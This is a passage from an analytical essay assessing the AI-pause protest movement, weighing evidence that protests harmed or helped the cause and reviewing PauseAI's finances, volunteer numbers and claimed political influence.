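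The security incidents are the best explanation for the pauses, and probably for much of the talk about slowing down. The protesters' contribution is unproven. Executives' internal messages could change this assessment, and lawsuits sometimes force companies to disclose them. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to children.

### Looking for harm

Campaigners have good reasons to look for their successes, but nobody is paid to look as carefully for their failures. Harm is also as hard to detect as benefit. If a blockade or an attack lowered support for a pause by 1 percentage point, detecting the drop would take two surveys with almost 80,000 people in total. No published poll has shown that an AI protest reduced support, but this is only weak evidence that none did.

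Damage to the movement's reputation is easier to find. After an alleged threat led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025, Transformer began an article on whether AI safety should become a mass movement by describing that threat. Readers of a fairly sympathetic publication therefore first encountered the activists as a possible danger. Transformer also reported that Stop AI and PauseAI had condemned violence, which may have limited the harm.

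Opponents have also used a campaign's organising against it. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* attacked Irreplaceable, the group behind October's walkouts, for offering student organisers $2,000 a week. It noted that the group hadn't disclosed its donors and that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety. It connected the campaign with Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted fraudster who was once a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. A sceptic quoted in the article called the campaign astroturfing.

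The association with Bankman-Fried is a smear, since his crimes have nothing to do with whether students want to pause AI. The questions about money are fair. Whether the article did measurable damage is unknown. The small size of the walkout in San Francisco is weak evidence that it did, because the walkout fell on a Tuesday and the students may never have seen the article.

Lost bills are another possible source of evidence. The best known is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI systems to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated systems by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Technology companies and several members of Congress had also lobbied against it. Nothing in Newsom's veto letter or the public dispute suggests that protesters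 caused the veto.

Evidence from one veto can't rule out a less visible loss, in which a politician decides not to introduce a bill because the subject has become embarrassing. Such bills leave no record, but campaigners could look for them by asking sympathetic legislators' staff and policy organisations, in confidence, whether a protest has ever made their work harder. The interviewer should be someone who doesn't work for the campaign.

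### PauseAI's money and results

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in three years, but that figure understates the resources its campaigns used, because volunteers did much of the work. Fournes, for example, worked full-time without pay for two years. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes said PauseAI would run out of money in October. They wanted $300,000 a year to keep operating, about $1 million to expand as planned and $3.5 million to grow much faster.

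The organisation outlasted its deadline. In November Fournes was still giving interviews as its head. Sabah's *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı* reports that he put the chance of a major AI-related cyber disaster within a year at about 50 percent. The British chapter also organised a march that month, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes several people there who feared extinction. But no announcement of new funding has been found. PauseAI may have found a donor, cut its staff or come to rely even more on volunteers.

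The British chapter was also short of money. In its appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK said it had enough for about three months at its minimum rate of spending. It had raised about £13,000 from individual donors and members in two months. At that rate it would raise £78,000 in a year, about £22,000 less than its annual running costs. The appeal had attracted no offers.

On this small budget, PauseAI has built more than most volunteer groups have. By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and the French chapter had over a hundred paying members and had started ten local groups in about half a year. A campaign before the AI summit in India produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. In Germany, 152 professors signed the German chapter's statement calling for limits on AI. These figures all come from PauseAI, but they describe things it could plausibly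 count.

Claims about influence need more care. Da Rui and Fournes say that the February conference in the European Parliament led Brando Benifei, one of the EU AI Act's chief authors, to suggest restrictions on developing systems beyond certain levels of capability. *One year of PauseAI UK* says instead that he suggested extending the Act's code of practice to systems that companies use internally. He may have said both. Neither account shows that the conference gave him the idea, since organisers usually invite speakers who already have something to say. Comparing his remarks with his earlier speeches would help to settle this.

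Da Rui and Fournes also claim that people who joined the London march because of present-day harms came to support a pause on their own at the assembly afterwards. If true, this would be valuable evidence that such people can be recruited to campaign against extinction risk. But the organisers reported no vote before the discussion, so the claim rests on their impression. Anonymous ballots at the start and end of the assembly would have tested it at little cost.

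PauseAI has clearly built an organisation and gained access to politicians, but it hasn't shown that it changed a law or a company's decision. A funder could learn more by checking how many of the 681 volunteers who signed up in the week of Coxon's warning were still active six months later. If a tenth were, PauseAI would have gained about 68 regular volunteers from one week of news. If only five were, the surge would have added almost nothing, and more alarming news would be unlikely to help until PauseAI became better at keeping volunteers.
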